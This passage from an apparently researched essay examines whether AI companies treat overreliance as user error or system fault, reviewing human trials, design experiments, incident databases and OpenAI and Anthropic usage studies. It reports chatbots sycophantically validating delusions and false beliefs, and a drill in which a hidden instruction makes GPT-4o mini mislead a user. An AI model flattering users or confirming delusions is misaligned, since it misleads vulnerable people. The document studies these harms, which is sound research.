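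It is less clear who should run the equivalent trials for overreliance. Weidinger and Isaac give model developers the main responsibility for testing capability and application developers the main responsibility for testing human interaction. This division makes sense when a hospital builds an app on another company's model, but OpenAI and Google have much less excuse for leaving interaction testing to others, because they make both the models and the chatbots people use.

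### What research topics and budgets can show

The framing hypothesis also predicts that what a company tests affects what it pays to fix. The best evidence would be spending on each harm before and after the company began measuring it, but surveys of tests don't provide this. Reuel and colleagues looked for "financial costs", but these are the costs of training and running a model, with no breakdown of what the developer spent on safety.

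Other possible sources also provide little information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including how they allocate computing power. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also revised their questions and added companies. Training compute, how people use the models after release, and the models' effects were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

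Published research offers a rough substitute. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) searched generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six US universities for work on areas where deployed AI carries high risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, papers on these areas made up 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers, or about 4%. The universities' share was 6%.

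The breakdown by topic is more useful for the framing hypothesis. The companies had 24 papers on accuracy, which includes hallucination and coding errors, but only six on "behavioral" risks, which concern how a model might influence people. The universities had 28 and 16. So companies published four times as many papers on accuracy as on behavioral risks, while universities published less than twice as many. None of the behavioral papers covered addiction or forming relationships with AI.

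This is what we'd expect if companies gave more attention to faults in the model than to problems with its users, but the categories don't divide cleanly that way. Strauss and colleagues identified behavioural papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasive" and "reward-hacking". Sycophancy and reward hacking are faults in a model. The list doesn't include "overreliance" or "automation bias", so a Microsoft paper on overreliance could be missing from the behavioural total. The search also left out system cards and ended a month before OpenAI's sycophantic update.

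Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices partly to commercial incentives and partly to a concern with existential risk, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. If they are right about the second cause, how a company frames harm does affect its research. A company that blames the model for every harm may study the model in great detail and test its outputs more, but learn very little about the people using it because it doesn't run human-subject evaluations.

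Published papers are only one proxy for a budget, and each of the others has its own problems.

| Proxy for spending | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Topics the company lets its staff publish on | The company may keep its most useful work secret, and one paper can cost far more than another |
| Published tests | Harms the company measures | Running an existing benchmark costs little, so many results needn't mean much spending |
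| Staff numbers | How many people work mainly on a harm | Engineers on ordinary product teams may do much of the fixing |
| Computing power | Priority given to training and automated testing | Human trials use little computing power, so a company that ran many could appear to neglect safety |
| Grants to outsiders | Questions the company wants other people to study | A grant may be generous for a university and trivial for the company |
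| Product changes | Problems the company decided to fix | Rewriting a system prompt and retraining a model can both appear as one change |

Product changes are the closest match to what the prediction describes, because they require the company to act on the harm. To use them as evidence, a researcher would need to find out when the company first tested for the harm and when it fixed it, then check whether a lawsuit or a run of bad publicity had prompted both.

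### The cost of human trials

The main rival to the framing hypothesis is cost. Suppose users accept 30% of a chatbot's wrong answers, and the company hopes that a new design has reduced this to 25%. It recruits two groups of volunteers, gives each group one version, and shows every volunteer one wrong answer. By the usual standards, the test should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The second figure is called the test's power. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

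n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much each group's result would vary by chance. The size of the improvement matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% would require only about 290 people per group.

The company needs about 2,500 volunteers to compare two versions. It could manage with fewer by showing each person ten wrong answers. But a trusting person will tend to accept many of them, so ten answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of ten people. If the correlation between one person's decisions is a modest 0.1, the company would need about 480 people, or 240 per group.

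The same arithmetic helps explain why companies can run trials of malicious misuse with so few people. About 20 people per group are enough to detect whether a model raises the success rate on a dangerous task from 10% to 50%. Detecting a small change in trust takes far more volunteers, regardless of whom the company blames for the harm.

Time is a better excuse than money for not running large human studies. Vaccaro and colleagues note that these studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models change from week to week. By the time a company knows how people respond to one version, it may have replaced that version, whereas it can simply rerun an automated test. Money alone is a weak excuse, because at a hypothetical $20 per volunteer, the study of 2,500 people would cost $50,000 in fees, which a company training frontier models can afford.

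Vaccaro and colleagues propose a compromise for misuse that could also work for overreliance. Researchers would use past human trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to what people do, then use each new model's scores to predict the trial's result. They would repeat the trial only as a spot check or when the prediction looked worrying. At least for overreliance, a prediction based on older models could fail if a new model's errors are harder to spot.

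A good reply to the argument from cost is that companies already experiment on far more people than this. OpenAI, for example, A/B tested its April 2025 update. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies collect prompts, error records and figures on each user's engagement. Recruiting 2,500 volunteers may be slow, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can randomly assign them to two versions of a screen without recruiting anyone.

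The company could also study errors that already occur, rather than unethically planting wrong answers in people's conversations. If 2% of answers are wrong, 62,500 answers per group would contain about 1,250 errors. The company could give one group a design that highlights uncertain claims, use a grader to find the errors afterwards, and compare what the two groups did next.

A company can estimate an acceptance rate from ordinary use only if it can see what people do with faulty answers. A coding assistant can often record whether a programmer keeps a faulty line, deletes it or runs a test that exposes it, so the cost of recruiting volunteers is a poor reason for not having an acceptance rate for coding tools. In a medical conversation, the company sees the person say "thanks" and close the app, but not whether she changes her dose. To find out, it would have to contact her later, which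 would bring back much of the expense and delay of a human trial and create a serious privacy problem.

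## Experiments on what causes overreliance

Companies often can't see whether a user acted on a wrong answer, but researchers can measure this in experiments. They show groups of people the same wrong answers in different product designs and compare how many each group accepts. If they assign the designs at random, the groups should be about equally careful on average, so a large difference in acceptance probably comes from the design. Calling overreliance a user error would then be incomplete at best, because similar users would have made fewer errors with a different design.

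### How researchers measure reliance

Many experiments use the switch fraction, the share of people who change their first answer to match the machine's. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) refines this measure by leaving out cases where the person already agreed with the advice, because there was no decision to make. It also scores good and bad advice separately, so a design that makes people ignore all advice doesn't look like a success.

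The acceptance rate still depends on how far people must move towards advice to count as relying on it. In one task, people guessed how many beans were in a jar, saw an estimate attributed to ChatGPT and guessed again. When the estimate was no better than their own first guess, people who saw ordinary advice moved at least slightly towards it in 85% of cases, moved more than halfway in 61% and adopted it almost completely in 32%.

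Overreliance is even harder to measure in conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's reply can be partly right, and that someone might accept its argument but not its recommendation. For writing and code, they suggest measuring how much people change a draft before using it. For personal advice, they suggest checking days or weeks later whether people got what they wanted, and counting it as overreliance if they relied on the chatbot and didn't. The later check would catch harms that a quick test misses, but it would also count bad luck as overreliance, for example when someone follows sound career advice and then loses her job in a recession.

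Employers could also test their own staff. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an organisation deliberately worsen an AI system's output and see whether people notice, much as security teams send staff fake phishing emails. In the paper's demonstration, a hidden instruction tells GPT-4o mini to mislead the user, and the model confidently links a heart sound to the wrong disorder. The organisation would first choose how serious a mistake to plant and assess how dangerous the drill might be. Afterwards it would correct any harm and debrief the people involved. Hunter and colleagues would allow drills for work such as nuclear command only in a separate training environment.

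They define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. By this definition, a doctor who accepts a planted misdiagnosis would usually be overrelying. A patient who accepts a wrong dose with no idea of the right one might not be, unless "alone" includes ringing a pharmacist.

The proposed remedies start with the user. Someone who fails a drill gets a warning, then perhaps a training course, and the organisation considers wider changes if many people fail. Starting with the user is reasonable if one doctor in 50 misses the error, but if 30 do, the cause is more likely to be the software or the workload, and warning each doctor won't fix either.

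### An assistant that asks questions first

Even a helpful feature can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. Each person saw three prepared answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one answer proposed a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within a week. Half the participants received the answers directly. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

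People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, while the other group accepted 39%. They also spent less time reading the answers, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. In the harm formula, an increase from 39% to 52% would cancel out a fall in the model's error rate from 2% to 1.5%.

Some of the increase may have been reasonable, because the questions let the assistant tailor its answers. Without them, it picked between the options at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes. A comparison within the group that answered questions avoids most of this problem. These people accepted 60% of faulty answers when the mistake was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in another part. Each mistake appeared equally often in both cases. Being asked about a part of the plan seems to have made people less likely to notice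 a mistake in it.

People who answered clarifying questions also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% instead of 61%. If these rates applied to 1,000 real answers, of which 2% were wrong, the questions would lead people to accept about 147 more correct answers and about three more wrong ones. That would be a good trade for someone buying earbuds, but perhaps not for someone changing the dose of a drug. Microsoft, whose Copilot Health asks follow-up questions, should therefore test whether those questions make patients less likely to catch a mistake.

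A satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem, because people who answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and their general trust in it was no different.

### Warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a nearly word-for-word copy of OpenAI's usual notice with 186 medical students. For each of three ambiguous cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, then read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT of why the other diagnosis was correct. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

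The paper's title overstates what the experiment shows. The students took so little notice of ChatGPT that a warning could do little to reduce its influence. The result is also too imprecise to rule out the warning either halving or doubling the odds that a student changed her diagnosis. Because both diagnoses were plausible, a student who changed her mind hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

Bo and colleagues found a larger effect among people who took more advice. They gave 400 people difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, along with either ordinary advice or one of three altered versions. The first ended with a reminder to verify the information, the second highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and the third gave an argument for an answer without stating the answer. The table compares these results with those of Zheng and colleagues,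 with the figure for the ordinary design first.

| Change to the design | Task | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to verify (Bo and colleagues) | Logic questions | 56% to 44% | 66% to 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted (Bo and colleagues) | Logic questions | 56% to 38% | 66% to 52% |
| Answer implied but not stated (Bo and colleagues) | Logic questions | 56% to 37% | 66% to 58% |
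| Clarifying questions first (Zheng and colleagues) | Everyday decisions | 39% to 52% | 61% to 76% |

Small design changes alone shifted the acceptance rate for wrong advice by 12 to 19 percentage points. Effects this large are hard to reconcile with the view that overreliance is simply the user's fault. But even with the best of Bo's designs, people accepted more than a third of the wrong advice.

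Of the three designs, only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. No design clearly helped with the jars of beans. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed warning to lose its effect as people get used to it. This may partly explain why a new reminder helped their volunteers while a familiar one did not help the medical students.

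TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a research review published in June also found that warning labels may be a weak safeguard. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks that dropping medical disclaimers will make people worry less about false advice and use chatbots more. If labels do as little as Kıyak and colleagues' result suggests, removing them may do little harm, but a company that keeps them can't claim that they do much to protect its users.

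Warning the model may work better than warning users, who may ignore the warning. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a test in which chatbots often repeated and elaborated on false medical details that researchers had put into the questions. Adding a one-line caution to the prompt sharply reduced this.

### Uncertainty, explanations and sources

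According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), language models systematically fail to convey how uncertain they are, which can lead people to rely on wrong answers. The obvious remedy is to display the uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of displaying it with 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on half of them.

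Shading each word according to the model's uncertainty made people agree with its answers 73% of the time instead of 67%. Neither a single score for the whole answer nor a diagram showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step significantly changed agreement. But the diagram made people check sources less often. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty. None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate.

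Shading words thus increased reliance here, whereas highlighting them reduced it in Bo's experiment. Bo's participants had already committed to an answer, which may have made them more likely to look for faults in the advice. The underlying numbers are also easy to misread, because they reflect how likely the model was to choose each *word*, and a false sentence can consist of highly probable words. Plain language may work better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

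Explanations can also increase overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two studies. In the first, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Participants said that good explanations made them more willing to rely on an answer. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of the second, larger experiment, explanations increased reliance, while sources helped people reject wrong answers.

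Sources help only if people read them. One participant in the first study accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then looked at the sources and realised ChatGPT had the board size wrong. Other participants became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. A company that made its model more consistent without making it more accurate would remove that clue.

### Making people think first

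Designers can also use "cognitive forcing functions", which make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in 2021 that these can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Bo's implied answers are a recent example, since people have to work out what the model is recommending.

The drawback is that people may not bother. In the jar experiment, Bo's model explained its method but left out the final calculation. People then moved towards bad estimates in 57% of cases instead of 85%, but towards good ones in only 67% instead of 91%. They also rated this advice as less helpful. A company that judged designs by users' ratings would probably reject this one. OpenAI's A/B test similarly favoured the flattering model in April 2025.

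Users also cannot always tell when they need to think harder. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had made the right choice. Telling users to check when they are unsure would therefore miss many of the cases where checking matters most.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A single session is too short to show whether a chatbot's manner makes people emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial and published it in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI was therefore studying dependence in people, with its own design as a possible cause, at least seven months before it published its first score for emotional reliance in its models' replies. This counts against the idea that it needed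 to blame the model before it could study dependence in people.

The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

Among people who spent similar amounts of time with ChatGPT, those assigned to either voice became slightly less dependent than those assigned to text, and the engaging voice had the larger effect. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. All these differences were about a tenth of a point or less on scales of four or five points.

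These results don't support the view that a warm manner causes dependence. But an automated classifier counted 47% of the text version's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The voices also differed from text in both content and sound, so it's hard to know which feature mattered.

People with the engaging voice talked to ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and those with text for 4.4. If a voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, comparing people who spent equal time with ChatGPT will hide part of the effect.

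**Time spent.** People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The voices' advantages over text also faded among heavy users, particularly for the neutral voice. That finding is only partly experimental, because the researchers assigned the voice but not the amount of use.

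**Users' own traits.** People who had used companion chatbots before the trial became more dependent, and those with a stronger tendency to get attached to others became lonelier. People who trusted ChatGPT more were also more dependent, but the researchers measured trust at the end, so it could have been a result of the dependence. The strongest predictor of dependence at the end was dependence at the start, but the starting measurement came after a week of use and might already include some of the design's effect. This weakens the evidence that the user matters more than the design.

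The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely overall. It also provides little evidence about extreme use, because participants exchanged roughly 11 messages a day with ChatGPT, while Bowen Wan averaged more than 200.

### The same user with a different chatbot

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues kept the user roughly the same and changed the chatbot. The model Kimi K2 simulated a user who brought up conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and signs of psychosis or mania in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The simulated user talked to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT app, where research assistants pasted in every message by hand, and through the API, which lets software send messages directly to a model.

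In the app, after adjusting for severity, graders recorded about a third as much bad behaviour from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o. This behaviour included treating a delusion as true and raising the emotional stakes. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-5's timing is probably better for someone who is getting worse.

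The models also behaved differently through the API than in the app. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the app, where it was 40 times as likely to refer the user to help. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. OpenAI provides these API versions specifically so that people can evaluate its chat models, but researchers can't adjust API results to match the app because they wouldn't know in which direction to adjust them.

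In the API tests, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good on these prompts in mid-August 2025, but by early October the ratio had reversed. OpenAI's update of 3 October may explain the change. A user whose delusion GPT-5 encouraged in August might have met with resistance in October, even if the user was just as gullible.

Because the user was simulated, these results are evidence only about the system's part in the harm. Each version of the chatbot had only 14 conversations, and human graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours. The simulation could also become absurd. In one conversation, the user claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital while still typing, and GPT-5 responded as if this were normal.

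### What users contribute

Random assignment can show that design affects overreliance, but it doesn't rule out that users matter too. Some people are much better than others at catching mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave them plausible misinformation. The least reliant participants read the task carefully and examined the answer in detail. The most reliant skipped the initial reading, copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted a false statement even after hesitating over it. Users can change these habits, although the habits may also be signs that someone was tired or didn't care about the task.

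Motivation also affects how much people rely on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Buçinca's finding that people who enjoy effortful thinking less are more likely to rely too much on AI. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on bad advice when checking it is more worthwhile. Someone deciding about her own epilepsy drugs has far more reason to check than a volunteer choosing imaginary earbuds, so real users who know how to check may be more careful than these experiments suggest.

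The clearest case for user error comes from Zheng's experiment. After it ended, the researchers explained each planted mistake and asked whether people had noticed it. People had accepted the faulty part of the plan in 92% of the cases where they hadn't noticed the mistake, and in 24% of the cases where they said they had. Those who really had noticed can fairly be held responsible for accepting the faulty part, but some may have claimed to have noticed only because they were embarrassed to admit they hadn't.

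People's accounts of their own habits are also a poor guide to whether they catch AI errors. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI, yet the group as a whole accepted nearly half of the faulty answers.

Knowledge of AI doesn't reliably protect people from overreliance. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Those assigned a version of ChatGPT with planted errors scored significantly lower than those assigned an error-free version. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it clearly didn't protect them fully.

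The public has less basis for judging a chatbot's advice. In a University of Oxford study, chatbots often gave people a mix of good and bad health information, which people struggled to tell apart, and the models' benchmark scores did not match how well they worked with real users. If neither side can be relied on to catch the error, telling patients to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

Education might still help people decide when to ask a chatbot. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested two short lessons on 592 Australian adults without a university education (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*). Their main outcome was whether people *intended* to ask ChatGPT about lower-risk and higher-risk health problems. A lesson could change those intentions without making anyone better at spotting a wrong answer, so researchers would need to measure the acceptance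 rate separately.

### The limits of short paid tasks

Participants in most of these experiments earn a little money for making decisions that won't affect them. Bo's participants earned $1.28 for about ten minutes' work, plus an average bonus of seven cents. Someone paid that little might accept an answer just to finish. But people who know they're in an experiment may suspect a trick and check more than usual. These biases have opposite effects on measured overreliance, and nobody can tell from the results which is stronger.

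Researchers also include far more errors than most people encounter in ordinary use. Half the answers in Villavicencio's experiment were wrong, as were two-thirds in Zheng's, so anyone who noticed a few errors would have good reason to distrust the rest. People using a chatbot that is right 98% of the time get little practice at catching mistakes and have a sensible reason not to look for them, so they might accept a considerably higher share of its wrong answers.

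The choice of error also affects the result. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues compared answers that broke a stated requirement with answers that misreported a source. Six people caught the broken requirement and only one caught the factual error. Because people almost never found the factual errors, the researchers used broken requirements in the main experiment. The 39% and 52% from that experiment therefore apply to mistakes that people could find by rereading the instructions. People might accept factual hallucinations much more often.

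Participants in these experiments also saw fixed answers and usually could not ask a follow-up question. In ordinary use, a follow-up might expose a mistake or produce a more convincing defence of it.

The difference between two designs is more trustworthy than either design's acceptance rate, because low pay and suspicion affect both groups and so can't easily explain why one accepted more wrong answers. Even the differences may not carry over to another task, as Bo found with the logic questions and the jars. A company that wants to know how its warning affects patients would have to test that warning on medical questions, preferably for long enough that people stop noticing it.

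### Changing only the description

These experiments change the product and measure what users do. To test the framing hypothesis directly, researchers would have to describe the same event in different ways and measure whom people blame.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a painkiller, gets the wrong dose, takes it despite a general warning on the screen and ends up in hospital. One group of readers sees these facts under the headline "Man harmed after ignoring chatbot warning", and another sees them under "Chatbot gives man wrong dose". Both groups then divide the blame between the man and the company. Because the facts are identical, any difference in the average share of blame must come from the headline. The text of both versions would have to mention the warning. Otherwise only the first group would learn about it, and those readers might blame the man more because they had better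 evidence rather than because of the framing.

That experiment would provide evidence about how the public or a jury assigns blame. To learn about testing and spending, researchers would need to recruit the people who make decisions about them in companies. They could give product managers the same incident report, labelled either "user overreliance" or "misleading output", and ask them to divide a fixed budget between testing the model, studying its users and writing a clearer warning. If the label made no difference to how they divided the budget, the first two steps of the hypothesis would look much weaker.

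## Incident databases and usage records

Experiments can show which designs make people accept bad advice, but to measure how often this harms people in ordinary use, researchers need records of real events, such as databases of reported incidents and companies' conversation logs. Somebody has to classify each event before counting it, and the rules for doing so often include a judgement about whether the person or the system was at fault.

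### Counting overreliance

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, submitted by experts and members of the public. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three language models the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents, and all three models labelled 147 of them (11%) as overreliance. The yearly number of these incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as more people used AI. But overreliance accounted for a sustained share of all incidents, so much of the rise may reflect wider AI use and more reporting.

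The researchers defined overreliance as relying on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". This definition attributes the lapse to people, who do the checking and supervising. They also told the models to exclude systems that "simply made errors", so a false answer counted as overreliance only if someone had failed to catch it.

That someone doesn't have to be the user, since the instructions also covered cases where an AI made the decision alone when a human should have been involved, which may be a manager's fault. The same count could include an employee who followed faulty software because her employer told her to and one who didn't bother to check.

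It is also hard to judge whether verification was "adequate". A false answer usually does harm only if someone accepts it, so almost any check looks inadequate in hindsight. A fair judgement would depend on whether the person had the time and knowledge to do better, which a short incident description may not mention.

To test the labels, one of the researchers coded 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this good enough for describing trends, but not for stronger claims such as comparisons between categories. The models seem to have missed a lot. The researcher found overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had not labelled as such. If that rate held for the rest of the database, the models would have missed about 200 incidents, more than the 147 they found. (The published figures don't quite add up,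 because half the sample was supposed to come from incidents labelled as overreliance, but the results include only 37 of these.)

### Coding one incident twice

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, lawyers submitted a brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Under Ibrahim and colleagues' definition, this is overreliance, because the lawyers relied on the citations without adequately checking them. Someone who classified the incident by the fault in the output would call it a hallucination, because the model presented nonexistent cases as real.

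Both codes are correct, but a database that allowed only one cause per incident would count the brief as either user error or system fault, depending on the code chosen.

### How MIT codes the cause

The AI Risk Repository, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies risks that experts have written about. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) code each risk by the entity that causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and when it occurs. By the March 2026 version, they had collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and coded 1,480 of them this way.

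| Attribute | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The team codes the entity that a document presents as the main cause, so these percentages describe what experts write about, not how often AI or people cause harm. In the repository's first version, which drew on 43 frameworks, the shares were 51% for AI and 34% for humans, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The team has since added documents, which could have changed the shares even if AI had not become safer.

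The "human" category covers improper use, but also developers who choose poor training data or design a system maliciously. Someone classifying the risks would mark a poor choice of training data as human, even though it is a system fault for the purpose of blaming a company. The closest match to user error is risks classified as human, unintentional and after deployment. These make up only 4% of risks, and could include mistakes by a company's staff. Risks classified as AI, unintentional and after deployment make up 14%.

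Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from people and AI together. They put these under "other", but that category also contains risks whose cause is unclear, so its 20% share doesn't measure how many risks have a joint cause.

They also sort risks by type of harm. "Overreliance and unsafe use" comes under human-computer interaction, while "false or misleading information" comes under misinformation. A risk can belong to more than one type, so the invented citations would fit both. The overreliance entry starts with users "anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems" and covers both emotional dependence and bad decisions. A count of this category would therefore group people who fell in love with a chatbot with people who trusted its tax advice.

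The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview* uses a language model to apply the same scheme to the AI Incident Database. It classifies about half of the reported incidents as intentional, and malicious actors are the largest group, mostly through fraud and scams. The project warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. A faked video of a politician is likely to attract reports, but someone who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice and recovers may never tell anyone. The database therefore probably undercounts overreliance more than fraud.

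### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Companies can search their users' conversations for signs of harm without waiting for reports. In October 2025, when OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests, it also estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these shares came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some users are in both groups, so the two figures can't simply be added together.

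OpenAI identified these conversations using written guides, which it reviewed with outside mental-health experts. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The estimates are therefore based on the user's apparent state, while OpenAI's tests for the same harm grade the model's replies. OpenAI also reported a fall of about 80% in bad replies in real traffic, which doesn't show that fewer users became attached.

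Rare conditions are also difficult to count. Suppose 500 people in a million are in a crisis, and a detector finds 400 of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 900 people, and more than half would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and that small differences in method can change its figures considerably.

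Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused these states. OpenAI points out that mental-health symptoms exist in all societies, so any very large group of users will include people who have them. Someone might talk to ChatGPT all night because she is manic, or the conversations might be making her mania worse, and she would be counted the same way in either case. Attachment to ChatGPT does require using it, but the estimate can't show whether ChatGPT's manner encouraged the attachment or a lonely person would have grown attached to any chatbot.

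### Anthropic's study of weakened judgement

Anthropic has looked for signs that conversations might weaken users' judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated three kinds of "disempowerment potential" from none to severe: whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values.

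The scale for false beliefs depends on the AI's behaviour. A conversation is rated severe if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information. The other two scales depend mostly on the user's behaviour. A conversation is rated severe for value judgements if the user "systematically outsources moral judgment", and for actions if the user hands over many decisions. For example, if Claude confirms a woman's unfounded belief that her husband is spying on her, the rating depends on Claude's reply. The rating depends largely on her habit of asking if she keeps asking Claude whether she is a bad wife.

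About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically sought the validation, received it and built on it, so the model and the user both contributed.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In some of these, people had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice won't go back and tell the chatbot.

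The two companies' figures in the table aren't comparable, even where they look similar, because one heavy user could account for dozens of Anthropic's conversations but would count only once in OpenAI's weekly figure.

| Measure | Rate | Unit | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | Weekly users | Signs from the user |
| Heightened attachment (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Weekly users | Signs from the user |
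| Severe potential for false beliefs (Anthropic) | 0.076% | Conversations | The AI's replies |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis (Anthropic) | About 0.3% | Conversations | The user's circumstances |
| Signs of an adopted false belief (Anthropic) | 0.048% | Conversations | The user's statements and actions |

Anthropic validated its classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe would still pass.

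Anthropic's transcripts come closer to showing cause than OpenAI's counts, because they can show Claude confirming a belief and the user then acting on it. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell what the user had believed the day before or what she would have done without Claude.

The same problem affects the trend over time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. That increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or better models may have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, leaving troubling conversations as a larger share of the sample.

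Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but below average when they had acted against their values. This may be because only the second group knew something had gone wrong. A company that relied on ratings would therefore miss the users who were most misled.

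The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training might contribute to disempowering replies. They used a model that scores replies during training to choose among Claude's answers to 360 difficult prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, which suggests that the scoring model neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor corrected it.

Companies could get better evidence of cause by extending an ordinary A/B test of a new model to several months and comparing signs of attachment in the two groups.

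### Whether users had a warning

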